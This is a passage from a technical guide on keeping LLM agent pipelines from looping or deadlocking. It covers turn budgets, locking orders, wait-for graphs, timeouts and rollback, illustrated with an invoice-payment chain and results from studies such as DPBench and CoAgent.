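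Training the model worked much better. DeLoop trains the model to prefer the agent's first later action that breaks a loop over the repeated call. This cut the share of runs that looped to 6.1% and the average run from 15.0 to 4.7 steps, with about the same share of tasks solved. The trained model also gave up or finished sooner. At 250 points where the original model had looped, it ended the task 24.0% of the time, compared with 3.6% before training.

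A company can use this method only if it can train its model, and the effect varies between tasks. In ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science experiments, a version trained on more varied examples still looped in 83.5% of runs, so such a model would still need limits at run time.

A simpler intervention is to tell the agent to finish. *RADAgent* (Guo, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) runs 16 agent steps in sequence to process genetic data from crayfish. When an agent repeats an identical call, the program tells it to stop using tools and write a summary. The program sent this message 14 times, and the loop ended in 12 cases. In the other two, the agent continued to the cap of 200 tool calls.

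Of the 12 steps in which the nudge ended the loop, eight succeeded and four still failed, including all three at one stage of the pipeline. The agents may have been looping at that stage because they couldn't do the task. Fourteen cases from one system with one model are too few to predict how often a nudge would work elsewhere.

### Agents that keep going after the work is done

*AgentLoop* (Zheng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a control for agents that keep calling tools after they have the information they need. The program treats a round as a repeat of the previous one if both use the same tools and their arguments and results are identical or similar enough. The similarity score combines a comparison of the text (weighted 0.55) with the share of words that the two texts have in common (0.45).

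High similarity suggests that another round would add little. Before the program ends the run, a language model also checks whether the draft answer covers the whole request, whether the evidence supports it and whether another tool call is necessary. If the answer is complete and the rounds have stopped changing, the program ends the run. If the program has the evidence it needs but the answer is incomplete, it asks for a better answer instead of more tool calls.

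AgentLoop would therefore do little about the vendor agent at the dead register. Zheng and colleagues' rules give missing evidence priority over the similarity test, and the evidence is still missing, so the program would request another tool round each time until it reached its general limit. It needs a detector like OpenDev's alongside it.

On the tasks it was designed for, AgentLoop cut total token cost by up to 88.44% relative to the compared systems. When the researchers switched off the completeness checks on ToolBench, a set of tasks that require several online services, the average number of rounds rose from 3.4 to 7.4 and accuracy fell from 94% to 61%. They switched off several parts together, so the result doesn't show how much the similarity test contributes. In a test on 96 hand-labelled requests, with difficult ones over-represented, about one in six of the completeness check's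 positive results was wrong (a precision of 0.84).

### Two agents that rephrase the same request

All of these detectors have trouble when two agents repeat a request in new words. The approval agent might write, "Please confirm the supplier's bank account", and in the next round, "Can you verify the supplier's account details?" The hashes of these sentences differ, and a comparison by shared words gives only 0.3 because they share three of their ten distinct words. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their test treats a paraphrase as a change and may therefore allow another round. If the agents exchange messages without making tool calls, a detector that examines only tool calls has nothing to compare.

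A program could compare the messages by meaning, using a model that places similar texts close together. That would catch more paraphrases, but it might also mistake a legitimate question about one invoice for a repeat of a question about another when only a number differs. A fixed format for requests is easier to check. Each question could carry a type, such as "confirm bank account", and an invoice number, and the detector would hash only those two fields. If the same question comes back while the supplier's record is unchanged, the orchestrator can stop the exchange.

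This depends on the agent choosing the same type each time. A round cap and a hop count don't depend on the wording, so they should stay in place even with a good detector.

### Renewing a budget on evidence of progress

Hard caps can cut off legitimate long tasks, but a cap high enough for every task can let a loop run for a long time. Zheng and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Bai, Huang and colleagues in which coding agents used about 4.17 million tokens per task on average, compared with 3,390 for a chat about code. Token use also varied widely between runs of the same task.

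The number of calls doesn't separate useful work from waste. On one set of workflows, Zheng and colleagues found that two common agent frameworks made a similar number of model calls per request, but their measure of low-value work was 49.8% for one and 16.4% for the other. The measure also counts runs that used a tool and ended with a wrong answer, so it mixes repetition with ordinary failure.

A budget can instead start small and grow with evidence of progress. Suppose the vendor agent has to check four details on an invoice: the supplier's name, registration number, bank account and amount. It starts with ten turns and receives ten more whenever it completes a check. If it completes nothing in ten turns, the program stops it. With *m* checks and *B* turns per budget, the agent can take at most (*m* + 1)*B* turns, which is 50 here.

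Renewing the turn budget when an agent passes a check works only if the list of checks is fixed and each check can renew the budget only once. In the dispute over the supplier summary, the vendor agent repeatedly deleted and restored the bank details. If every restoration counted as progress, the budget would never run out. The evidence of progress also has to come from outside the agent, for example from a program that compares the bank account with the supplier's record, and not from the agent's statement that it is nearly finished.

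Open-ended research often has no fixed list of steps, so a person may have to decide on each extension. A cap also does less damage if the program checks for finished work before discarding a run. In 16 runs of the crayfish pipeline, Guo and colleagues found six steps in which the agent reached its cap although the required files were already complete. The program checked the files and continued to the next step, which avoided repeating the work.

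Their check mainly tested whether files existed, contained data and had the expected form. In a broader test, it found only 39 of 87 planted faults. Similarly, a completed invoice form would be poor evidence that its contents are correct.

### What to do when a limit is reached

The program first has to stop everything that belongs to the request, including helpers, queued retries and background scripts. Otherwise the vendor agent may stop while a script it started keeps querying the register. If a tool call is still in progress, the program should record its outcome as unknown until it can check what happened.

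Next, it saves the conversation, the completed tool calls, their results and the state of every counter. Saving the counters prevents a restart from resetting the agent's budget. OpenDev saves the conversation however a run ends and keeps a log of file changes so that users can undo them.

The orchestrator also needs a status that distinguishes interrupted jobs from completed ones. In the crayfish pipeline, each step ends with a machine-readable status marker, which the orchestrator uses to decide whether to continue, retry or call a repair agent. When AgentLoop reaches its round limit, it returns the best answer that its evidence supports. Like CrewAI's forced answers, that answer needs a flag showing that the run hit its limit.

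A useful partial report for an invoice would state that the supplier's name and the amount match the records, that the bank account is still unverified, that the register returned three errors, and that no money has moved. A clerk can then call the supplier without repeating the first two checks. The request for help should also give the limit that stopped the run, the cost so far and the choices, such as ten more turns, a corrected invoice or cancellation. If nobody answers, the invoice should stay on hold.

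The program should not discard a run as soon as it detects a loop. Across six models, Chen and colleagues found that 59.5% of looping runs failed, compared with 33.4% of runs without loops. Harder tasks may cause both loops and failures, so the difference doesn't prove that looping caused the failures. About four in ten looping runs still succeeded, which supports warning the agent first and asking a person only if the looping continues.

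The code that escalates failures needs testing too. Guo and colleagues removed a file that one step required, leaving no backup. The orchestrator should have called the repair agent, but it retried the step five times instead, and the run timed out.

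## Arranging shared resources so that agents do not block each other

Turn caps and deadlines can stop a loop, but they do little to resolve a deadlock. Blocked agents take no turns, so they never reach a turn cap. A deadline ends the wait but leaves the invoice unpaid, and if the agents restart in the same way, they may block each other again. A designer can instead arrange the records, and the way agents request them, so that a deadlock cannot occur.

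### The four conditions for a deadlock

*System Deadlocks*, a 1971 survey by Coffman, Elphick and Shoshani, lists four conditions that must all hold for a deadlock to occur. The survey covers operating systems, where programs compete for disks and files, but the conditions apply equally to agents.

Suppose suppliers 114 and 203 belong to the same group, share a bank account, and both send an invoice on the same morning. One copy of the vendor agent takes the first invoice and locks record 114. Another takes the second and locks record 203. Because the account is shared, each copy has to update both records, so each requests the record the other has locked, and neither can continue.

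*Mutual exclusion* means that only one agent at a time can use a resource, which is the purpose of the locks here. *Hold and wait*, which Coffman and colleagues call "wait for", means that an agent keeps what it has while it waits for more. *No preemption* means that nothing can take a resource from an agent before the agent has finished with it. *Circular wait* means that the agents wait in a circle, each for something that the next one holds. In the example, the circle has only two agents.

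A resource can be a record, a device, a program or another agent's answer. In the earlier deadlock between the vendor agent and the approval agent, the circular wait involved one lock and one unanswered question, so a designer who lists only the locks will miss some deadlocks.

### What it costs to remove a condition

All four conditions are necessary for deadlock, so removing any one of them prevents it. Coffman and colleagues describe a way to remove each of the last three and credit these methods to J. W. Havender. They also point out that mutual exclusion can't be removed for every resource. For example, two programs can safely share a file only while neither is changing it.

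A designer can still remove mutual exclusion for part of the work. Both copies of the vendor agent could read the two records at once, or each could work on its own copy of the data. But an agent may then act on old information. If a clerk blocks the shared bank account after an agent has copied the record, the agent may still approve the account. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that this risk is larger for agents than for ordinary programs, because a model reasons for seconds or minutes while a simple tool call takes milliseconds, and other agents can change the data in the meantime. The program can give every record a version number and reject an update if the number has changed since the agent read it, but the agent then has to redo the work.

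The program removes hold and wait by making each agent request everything it needs at once and granting either all of it or nothing. Each copy of the vendor agent would request records 114 and 203 together, and one copy would get both. This leaves some records locked but unused. The agent also has to know in advance what it needs, which is harder for a language model than for a fixed program. The vendor agent may discover the shared bank account only after it has opened the first record.

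A narrower version of this rule forbids an agent from holding a lock while it waits for another agent's answer. The vendor agent would save its work, release the record, ask its question and lock the record again when the answer arrives. This prevents the deadlock between the vendor agent and the approval agent, but the vendor agent has to check whether the record changed while it was unlocked.

Havender removes the no-preemption condition by making an agent give up what it holds whenever the program refuses it something else. Coffman and colleagues consider this convenient only when the program can easily save and restore the state of the resource. Giving up a record that an agent has only read may waste a few minutes of reasoning, but no program can take back a payment that has already left the bank. The two copies might also release their records, try again at the same moment and collide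 again, which would turn the deadlock into a livelock. A random delay before each retry makes this less likely.

The designer removes circular wait by numbering all the resources and requiring every agent to lock them in increasing order. Both copies of the vendor agent would then start with record 114. Whichever got it first could go on to record 203, while the other waited without holding anything.

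To prove this, suppose that any number of agents were waiting in a circle, each for a record held by the next. Each agent would be waiting for a record with a higher number than any it already held, so the record numbers would rise at every step around the circle. But the circle leads back to the first record, whose number would have to be higher than itself, which is impossible.

Locking records in numerical order takes little extra work when an agent knows in advance which ones it needs. If it discovers halfway through that it also needs a lower-numbered record, it has to release its locks and start again from that record. It may also have to lock a record long before using it.

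Another approach, which Coffman and colleagues call avoidance, leaves all four conditions in place. Before granting a request, the program checks whether every agent could still finish even if each one asked for the most it might ever need. It must therefore know those maximum needs in advance. According to a University of Virginia course text, fixed rules are far more common, and its author knows of no modern software that uses the banker's algorithm, the best-known avoidance method.

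### The dining philosophers and DPBench

The classic illustration of deadlock is the *dining philosophers problem*, usually credited to the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra. Several philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. If everyone picks up the left fork at the same moment, no forks remain, and each philosopher waits for a neighbour who is also waiting.

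*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) turns this problem into a test for language models. Each philosopher is an agent that can take the left fork, take the right fork, release its forks or wait. It can observe which forks it holds and whether the two beside it are free, but not the rest of the table. If two agents reach for the same fork, the lower-numbered agent gets it. An agent that gets both forks eats for one time step, then automatically puts them down, so no agent can hoard them, and is immediately hungry again.

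In simultaneous mode, all agents choose an action based on the same snapshot of the table. In sequential mode, they act one after another, and each sees the result of the previous action. The agents receive a description of the problem and instructions to avoid deadlock, eat as many meals as possible and share them fairly. The researchers did 20 to 30 runs in each condition, each lasting at most 30 time steps. They tested five models and a baseline that chose actions at random.

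The table shows results for five agents acting simultaneously under the default instructions, without messages. The 95% Wilson intervals show how much uncertainty remains with so few runs.

| Agents | Deadlocked runs | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 4 of 30 | 13.3% | 5–30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5 of 20 | 25% | 11–47% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 11 of 20 | 55% | 34–74% |
| Grok 4.1 | 14 of 20 | 70% | 48–85% |
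| Llama 4 Maverick | 23 of 30 | 76.7% | 59–88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 of 30 | 90% | 74–97% |

Every model deadlocked more often than random choice, although the difference for GPT-5.2 is small enough to be chance. Hasan and BusiReddyGari attribute this to copies of the same model reasoning alike and therefore acting alike. In one run with three copies of GPT-5.2, each agent independently decided to follow a "consistent order", a well-known remedy, and took its right fork first. But "right" meant a different fork for each agent, so they deadlocked. Random agents deadlock less often because they rarely all make the same choice.

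The benchmark records a deadlock and ends the run as soon as every agent holds exactly one fork. But agents can release their forks, so some might have broken the circle on the next step. The deadlock rates therefore measure how often agents enter the blocked position, and agents may stay in it less often than that. If they all released their forks together and then reached for the same side again, they would be in a livelock instead.

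Taking turns helped some models much more than others. In sequential mode, GPT-5.2 had no deadlocks and Grok's rate fell to 25%, but Claude still deadlocked in 60% of runs. Hasan and BusiReddyGari suggest that some models make poor use of what they see other agents do. GPT-5.2 may have avoided deadlocks partly because the runs were short. In simultaneous mode, its deadlocks came after about 12 turns on average, but in sequential mode each action takes one time step, so five agents get only six turns each in 30 steps.

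### Messages, an ordering rule and a larger table

Hasan and BusiReddyGari then tried several changes with Gemini, the model that had deadlocked most often. One round of messages between neighbours lowered the deadlock rate only from 90% to 86.7%, a difference of one run in 30. Three rounds lowered it to 0%, as did including an ordering rule in the instructions. With ten agents instead of five, the rate was 10%.

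The first version of the paper was more pessimistic about messages. It reported that communication did not solve the problem and could make it worse, mainly because GPT-5.2's deadlock rate rose from 25% to 65% when agents could send one message per step. The paper stated that this pattern held in all conditions, but its own figures contradict this. Claude's rate rose only from 55% to 60%, a difference of one run out of 20, and Grok's fell from 70% to 60%, a difference of two runs.

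The first version also gives a good reason why a single message might not help. Each message reached the neighbours one step late, after the sender had acted. The agents also often didn't do what they had announced. With five GPT-5.2 agents acting simultaneously, actions matched stated intentions only 29% of the time. The later result with three rounds is consistent with this explanation. When all agents announce their plans at once, none can take the others' plans into account, but further rounds let them notice a clash and change their plans. The first version's finding therefore applies to brief, delayed messages, not to communication in general.

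Both the model and the protocol (the rules by which agents act and communicate) affect whether agents deadlock, although the second version concludes that only the protocol does. Changing the protocol cut Gemini's deadlocks from 27 in 30 runs to none in 20, a drop far too large to be chance. But under the same default protocol, the five models' deadlock rates ranged from 25% to 90%, and the intervals for GPT-5.2 and Gemini don't overlap.

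The researchers tested the remedies only on Gemini, except for the larger table, which they also tested on Llama. Other models might follow the ordering rule less reliably or fail to reach agreement in three rounds. Even for Gemini, no deadlocks in 20 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to 16%. The evidence for the ordering rule may be weaker still, because all 20 runs produced the same total number of meals. If the agents made nearly the same moves every time, the 20 runs provide little more evidence than one run would.

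The paper uses "resource ordering" to mean an odd-even rule rather than the global order described above. Odd-numbered and even-numbered agents reach first for forks on opposite sides. This prevents deadlock at a round table, because agents can deadlock there only if they all hold their left forks or all hold their right forks, and the rule makes some agents start on the left and others on the right.

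Supplier records have no left or right side, so if two odd-numbered copies of the vendor agent needed the same two records, the odd-even rule wouldn't determine which record to lock first. A payables chain would instead set the order by numbering the records, which DPBench doesn't test.

The result with ten agents may not apply to the payables chain. At a round table, a deadlock requires every agent to hold one fork, and ten agents are less likely than five to do this at the same time. GPT-5.2's deadlock rate similarly falls from 95% with three agents to 25% with five. In the payables chain, any two agents can deadlock over two records while the others keep working. Adding agents creates more pairs that can block each other, so deadlocks could become more likely as the chain grows.

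### Deadlock in office and server tasks

In *CoAgent*, Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured deadlock in more realistic work. They took five tasks from a simulated office with a calendar, e-mail and customer records, and five from a benchmark in which agents repair a live cluster of servers. For each task, they wrote a conflicting task for a second agent. They ran each pair ten times under several methods of coordination.

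With ordinary locking, an agent took a shared lock before reading and an exclusive lock before writing, and held all its locks until it finished. The agents deadlocked 0.81 times per trial on average. They completed the work only 1.04 times as fast as agents running one after another, because after each deadlock the program had to undo one agent's work and restart that agent.

The deadlocks usually followed the same pattern. Agents read widely at the start of a task, so each collected many shared locks. Then two agents each tried to change something the other had read. This can happen even with a single record. If two copies of the vendor agent both hold a shared lock on record 114 and both need to update it, each waits for the other to release its lock. Numbering the records doesn't help here, so an agent that might need to change a record should take the exclusive lock from the start.

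The average of 0.81 deadlocks per trial is a poor guide to how often deadlock occurs in ordinary use, because the researchers designed every pair of tasks to conflict. One trial can also contain several deadlocks, so the average is not the share of trials that deadlocked. The study does show that locks which work well in a database can become almost useless when agents hold them through minutes of reasoning.

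Agents with no coordination at all did much worse. They finished about 1.5 times as fast as agents running in turn, but only 13% of the trials ended in a correct state. In one case, while an agent was repairing servers that ran a faulty version of a program, another agent copied that version before the repair reached it. Both reported success, but the fault remained in the copy.

Lyu and colleagues' own system, CoAgent, avoids deadlock by ranking the agents before they start. The agents then work at the same time without locks. When a lower-ranked agent changes something that a higher-ranked agent has already read, the program notifies the higher-ranked agent, which decides whether to revise its work. Notifications only go to higher-ranked agents, so they cannot form a circle. This is like numbering the records, but with the agents numbered instead.

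The researchers also explain why notifying everyone would fail. Suppose one agent must set *x* to half of *y* while another must set *y* to half of *x*. Every change by one would prompt the other to change its own number, and they would never finish. With a ranking, the lower-ranked agent sets its number once, the other responds to the new value, and the work ends.

CoAgent was 1.4 times as fast as running the agents in turn but used about 15% more tokens. In five of 100 trials, a notified agent wrongly judged that a change didn't affect its work. The ranking rules out deadlock whatever the model does, but a correct result still depends on the model's judgement. The program also needs a way to undo actions that it has applied in the wrong order. It can't undo a payment, so it holds each payment until all lower-ranked agents have finished. One stuck agent could delay every later payment, so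 each agent still needs a deadline.

### Rules in prompts and rules in code

A designer could tell every agent to lock records in rising order, but Yang and colleagues expect only "limited and brittle guarantees" from such prompts, because their effect depends on how well the model follows instructions. In a chain that makes 5,000 lock requests a day, a model that follows the rule 99.9% of the time would break it about five times daily. Most of those errors would do no harm, but any of them could cause a deadlock if another agent held the wrong record at that moment.

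Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in agents, had this problem when its agents coordinated their work through a shared file. In January 2026, Cursor reported that agents held locks for too long, forgot to release them, or changed the file without taking the lock. In another post, Cursor said that more prompting didn't help and that 20 agents slowed to the pace of one to three. This is the company's own account, not a controlled experiment, but an ordering rule in a prompt could not prevent the errors it describes.

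When the rule is in code, the model can ask for a record but can't decide how the program locks it. The payables chain could give its agents access to supplier records only through a function like this:

```
def lock_records(agent, records):
    for record in sorted(set(records)):
        if any(held >= record for held in locks_of(agent)):
            raise WrongOrder(record)
        wait_for_lock(record, agent)
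```

If the vendor agent asks for records 203 and 114, the program sorts the list and locks 114 first. If the agent already holds 203 and asks for 114, the program refuses. It also refuses a second lock on a record that the agent already holds, which prevents two agents with read locks on the same record from both trying to upgrade to write locks. After a refusal, the calling program should release the agent's locks and retry with the complete list, but only a limited number of times.

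The proof that no circular wait can form now applies whatever the model writes, provided that agents have no other way to lock a record or wait for each other. Coffman and colleagues describe how this condition failed in IBM's OS/360 operating system. The system acquired storage, devices and data in a fixed order before starting each step of a job, but programs could still create a circular wait through a separate locking facility that did not enforce the order. In the payables chain, a question to another agent could also create a circular wait, so the program should refuse to send one while the sender holds a lock.

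Taking locks in a fixed order prevents circular waits, but if an agent crashes while holding a lock, the agents waiting for that lock will still wait forever. Giving each lock an expiry time prevents this. The program must then reject any late update from an agent whose lock has expired.

### Choosing a design

The simplest safe design is to run one agent at a time, so that each finishes its job and releases its locks before the next one starts. Having agents alternate single actions isn't enough, because they can keep their locks between turns, as Claude's agents kept their forks in DPBench's sequential mode. The orchestrator can apply the one-at-a-time rule within each group of suppliers instead of across the whole company, with one queue of invoices per group and the queues running in parallel, provided that jobs in different queues share no records. Taking turns is slower: in DPBench,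 GPT-5.2 produced 0.115 meals per time step in sequential mode and 0.446 in simultaneous mode. At its average response time of 1.6 seconds, that is one meal every 14 seconds compared with one every 3.6 seconds. The simultaneous figure overstates that mode's speed, because a deadlocked run stops and its lost time isn't counted. In Lyu and colleagues' tasks, running two agents in turn took only about 1.5 times as long as running them together without coordination.

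A fixed locking order enforced in code suits chains in which many jobs run at once and each needs a few records that the program can identify. It allows more parallel work than a single queue and guarantees that the locks it controls can't cause a deadlock. Locking smaller resources allows even more parallel work but gives the program more locks to manage. For example, if the program locks only a supplier's bank details, another agent can update the supplier's postal address at the same time.

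All-or-nothing reservation is a good choice when an ordinary program can list every record a job needs before any model starts. For the two related suppliers, a database query could find every record that uses the same bank account. The orchestrator would then reserve all of them together or leave the invoice in the queue. A job that needs ten records might wait indefinitely if smaller jobs keep reserving any of them, so the orchestrator should give older requests priority.

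In negotiation before commitment, agents agree on who goes first before any of them takes a resource. This may be the only option when the agents belong to different companies and no common program controls the locks. It is also the least certain of these designs, since the evidence for three rounds of messages comes from one model in one puzzle. If each message takes one model call, five agents make 15 calls in three rounds before any of them acts. The number of rounds needs a limit, and both companies' programs need the same rule for when the agents fail to agree, such as letting the invoice with the lower number go first.

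For the payables chain, a fixed order with very short locks is probably the best choice. An ordinary program finds the records that an invoice needs, locks them in rising order, copies the data and their version numbers, and releases the locks. The vendor agent then works on the copies without blocking other agents. When the agent has finished, the program locks the same records in the same order and saves the changes only if the version numbers have not changed. If a record has changed, the agent gets the new data and tries again. After three failed retries, the invoice goes to a clerk.

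## Detecting and breaking a deadlock in a running system

A fixed locking order prevents deadlocks over supplier records, but deadlocks can still form when agents wait for answers, tools or people. To find a deadlock, a program has to track who is waiting for whom.

### The wait-for graph

A *wait-for graph* records these waits as arrows. Each node is an agent, a tool or a person, and an arrow from A to B means A is waiting for something from B. The orchestrator adds an arrow when an agent sends a request, and deletes it when the reply arrives or the sender cancels the request. If an agent is waiting for a locked record, its arrow points to the agent that holds the lock. If the lock passes to another agent, the orchestrator redirects the arrow.

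The program needs to search for a cycle only when it adds or redirects an arrow, because no other change can complete one. It follows the arrows onward from the new arrow's target, and if they lead back to the new arrow's source, there is a cycle. The search takes far less time than a single model call.

Suppose the vendor agent wants to accept a supplier's new bank account.

| Step | Event | Waits on record |
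|---|---|---|
| 1 | The vendor agent asks the approval agent whether it may accept the account | vendor → approval |
| 2 | The approval agent asks the finance manager to sign off | vendor → approval → manager |
| 3 | The manager asks for the supplier's confirmation letter, which the vendor agent must send | vendor → approval → manager → vendor |
| 4 | The program follows the arrows from the vendor agent and gets back to the manager, who sent the latest request | The cycle is complete |

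If the program delivers no messages to an agent that is waiting for a reply, the manager's request stays in the queue, even though the vendor agent may well have the letter on file.

Each node should stand for one job. Two copies of the vendor agent working on different invoices need separate nodes, or the program may find cycles that don't exist. Each request in the manager's queue also needs its own node, because she can still handle the others while one is missing a letter.

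The program can't find a cycle if any of its waits are missing from the graph. *SyncPlan* (You, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem in a system where a language model plans the moves of a team of game characters. A plan in ordinary prose might tell a character to attack once a teammate arrives, which the program running the game can't reliably enforce. The model therefore has to write each wait as a command that names the teammate and the milestone. The game program checks these waits for cycles in every frame and requests a new plan if it finds one. In the payables chain, an `ask` tool could make waits explicit in the same way, provided agents have no other way to wait for each other.

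Waits on people are easier to miss. A manager who decides to hold a request until the letter arrives may not tell anyone, so the approval form should let her mark that she needs a document first, and from whom. The tianpan.co post *The Multi-Agent Deadlock That Hangs on Two Calendars* describes a nineteen-hour deadlock between two agents and two human reviewers, one using a Slack channel and the other a Jira queue. Each reviewer needs a fact that only the other reviewer's agent can supply, and neither knows that the other exists. The post illustrates the pattern but doesn't show how common it is.

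Some waits have no arrow, so the cycle search misses them and only a time limit catches them. A character in SyncPlan, for example, can wait for a condition in the game, such as an enemy becoming visible. Agents may also wait without having asked for anything, as Hasan and BusiReddyGari often observed in DPBench.

### When a cycle proves a deadlock

Chandy, Misra and Haas (1983), in *Distributed Deadlock Detection*, distinguish two kinds of waiting. If every agent in a cycle needs all the replies it has requested, the cycle is a deadlock, because no agent can proceed until the next one does. The same is true if each agent has only one open request, as in the table.

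A cycle doesn't prove a deadlock if an agent needs only one of several replies. Suppose the approval agent asks both the manager and her deputy, and either can sign. The cycle through the manager still exists, but the deputy's signature would free everyone. The agents are deadlocked only if the deputy gets stuck too, for instance by waiting for the same letter. So the program has to look for a *knot*, a group of waiting nodes in which no arrow leads out of the group and every member can reach every other by following the arrows.

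Real requests often mix the two kinds. The approval agent might need a confirmation from the bank and also a signature from either the manager or the deputy. Knapp, in *Deadlock Detection in Distributed Databases* (1987), knows of no familiar graph shape that identifies a deadlock among such requests. A program that has the whole graph can use elimination instead. It marks every node that isn't waiting, then marks each waiting node whose request the marked nodes could satisfy, and repeats this second step until nothing changes. The nodes left unmarked are deadlocked. If the deputy isn't waiting, the program marks the deputy, then the approval agent, then the vendor agent, then the manager. If the deputy is also waiting for the letter, the program can't mark any of the four, so they are all deadlocked.

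This method assumes that a running agent may eventually reply. Chandy and colleagues show that a detector has to assume this. If A is waiting for B, and B is in a loop that might never end, deciding whether A is permanently stuck means solving the halting problem, which no program can do in general. A deadlock detector therefore won't report a vendor agent that is waiting for an endlessly looping intake agent. Turn caps and budgets on the intake agent have to handle that case.

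A detector can also report a *phantom deadlock*, one that doesn't exist. This can happen when the approval agent has replied but the graph still contains the old arrow. According to Knapp, several published detection methods reported phantoms or missed real deadlocks, although their inventors had supposedly proved them correct. The orchestrator can reduce the risk of phantoms by numbering every request. Before it stops anything, it checks that each member of the cycle is still waiting on the same numbered request and that no reply is on its way.

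### Detection without an orchestrator

When the agents belong to different departments or companies, there may be no program that tracks every wait. Each agent's program records only whom that agent is waiting for. Chandy and colleagues' method for this case, *edge chasing*, sends short messages called *probes* along the arrows.

Every probe lists the agent being checked for deadlock, the sender and the receiver, in that order. In the bank account example, the vendor agent's program sends the probe (vendor, vendor, approval). The approval agent is also waiting, so its program sends (vendor, approval, manager). The manager's approval software forwards the probe on her behalf as (vendor, manager, vendor). The probe has returned to the agent being checked, so the vendor agent is deadlocked.

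A program discards a probe if its agent is still running or has already answered the sender's request. Otherwise it records which agent started the search and passes the probe on to every agent that its agent is waiting for. It does this only once per search, so probes can't circulate forever, and it erases the record when its agent resumes work.

One search sends at most one probe in each direction between any two agents that communicate. Ten agents that all communicate with each other would need at most 10 × 9 = 90 probes, and the example needs three. In the original design, a controller on each computer works out the local waits and sends probes only to other computers.

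Probes find cycles, so they prove a deadlock only when agents need all the replies they have asked for. When any one reply is enough, Chandy and colleagues use queries that require an answer. A waiting agent passes the query on and answers only after every agent it passed the query to has answered, while a running agent never answers. If the agent that started the search gets all its answers back, it is deadlocked. Both methods assume that messages between two agents arrive in the order sent. A crashed program can't forward a probe, so something else has to detect the crash.

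### Timeouts and leases

A timeout is much simpler than either kind of search and needs no graph. It also catches crashed agents, lost messages and waits that nobody recorded, but it doesn't distinguish a slow agent from a blocked one.

Suppose a company has measured how long the approval agent takes to answer. It answers 95% of questions within 90 seconds, 99% within four minutes and 99.9% within ten minutes. Each day, the chain handles 2,000 ordinary questions and deadlocks twice. Each false alarm wastes five minutes of agent work.

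| Timeout | False alarms per day | Share of alarms that are real | Time lost per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 seconds | 100 | 2% | 503 minutes |
| 4 minutes | 20 | 9% | 108 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 2 | 50% | 30 minutes |

The last column adds the work wasted on false alarms to the time spent waiting on the two real deadlocks. Ten minutes is the best of these timeouts because deadlocks are so rare that even a small share of slow replies causes more alarms than deadlocks do. A shorter timeout could be better if deadlocks were more common or each minute of delay did more harm.

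If the program cuts off slow replies at four minutes, it can't record how long they would have taken. It should log them as "more than four minutes" and occasionally let one run past the limit.

An agent's timeout also has to be longer than any wait it includes. The vendor agent's wait includes the approval agent's wait for the manager, so a ten-minute limit on the vendor agent is too short if the manager has four hours to answer. People need separate limits, measured in working hours. As tianpan.co points out, a tool has a roughly known response time, but a reviewer may be at lunch or may not have noticed the request. When a person's time runs out, the program should send a reminder or ask a deputy.

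A timer can also start a search for a deadlock instead of stopping anything. According to *Lock Management* in the PostgreSQL documentation, the database waits one second by default before it checks for a deadlock, and its developers recommend a delay longer than a typical transaction. Agents can take minutes over a job, so edge chasing would need a longer delay. An orchestrator that already has the graph can search it immediately and keep the timeout for waits that the graph doesn't show.

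A lock with an expiry time is called a *lease*. Many programs renew leases automatically while an agent is alive, but a deadlocked agent is still alive, so its lease never expires. The program should stop renewing an agent's lease when that agent starts to wait for another agent. If the program also gives each new lease a higher number, it can recognise late updates from an earlier holder.

### Choosing what to stop

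Breaking a deadlock may not require stopping an agent. In the bank account example, the orchestrator can interrupt the vendor agent's wait, have it send the letter, and then let it go back to waiting. *Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* (2026) also describes a system in which any question to a sleeping agent wakes it and cancels whatever it was waiting for, so a new question can never complete a cycle. But two agents that answer every question with another question could keep waking each other, so the system would still need a hop count.

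If nobody can provide the missing item, the orchestrator has to cancel one agent's work. According to Microsoft's *SET DEADLOCK_PRIORITY (Transact-SQL)*, when database sessions deadlock, SQL Server cancels the one with the lower priority, or the one that takes less work to undo if their priorities are equal. SQL Server then releases that session's locks and returns an error.

How hard it is to undo an agent's work depends less on the tokens it has used than on what it has done outside the chain. Stopping an agent after an hour of reading causes fewer problems than stopping one after a minute of writing to a supplier. The orchestrator should also count how often it has stopped work on each invoice. Otherwise it may keep choosing the same invoice, because work on it has always just restarted and little would be lost.

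Besides stopping the model, the orchestrator must release the agent's locks, cancel its open requests and delete its arrows. It must also withdraw the approval request from the manager's queue, or she may approve a job that no longer exists. If her answer arrives anyway, the request number shows that the answer is out of date.

### Undoing what the agent has done

A database can roll back a transaction so that none of its changes remain. Outside the database, the program often has to *compensate*, or take a second action to counteract the first, such as cancelling a booking. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) points out that this second action needs its own permissions, can fail and may leave some of the first action's consequences in place. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works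 on long-running agents.

*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) describes a recovery program that works outside the model. The program logs every tool call with its inputs and results, and pairs each tool with another that reverses it, such as "cancel flight" for "book flight". After a failure, it retries the call if the fault seems temporary, then looks for an alternative. If neither works, it undoes the completed calls in reverse order, because later actions may depend on earlier ones, and adds a report to the agent's history. For example, if the vendor agent created a supplier record and then attached a bank account, the program must detach the account before it deletes the record.

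In one test, an agent had to book flights for three people, but the third booking always failed, so it had to cancel the first two. With RAC, the agent left no bookings behind in two of three runs. An ordinary agent failed all three runs, with or without recovery instructions in its prompt. *SagaLLM* (2025), an earlier system that plans the work and its reversals in advance, succeeded once. When Perera and colleagues replaced the model with the more capable GPT-5.4, all four methods failed every run. Three runs per method are too few to rank the methods, but they show that compensation can fail even in a simple case.

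RAC also assumes that a tool has no side effects if it finds no way to reverse the tool's action. This is wrong for a payables chain, because RAC would treat an e-mail to a supplier as harmless. It is safer to have developers list which tools only read data, and to call a person about any other tool that has no reversal. Undoing one agent's work may also interfere with other agents. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) notes that agents running at the same time may have already acted on the changes being reversed.

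### Why a restarted agent may behave differently

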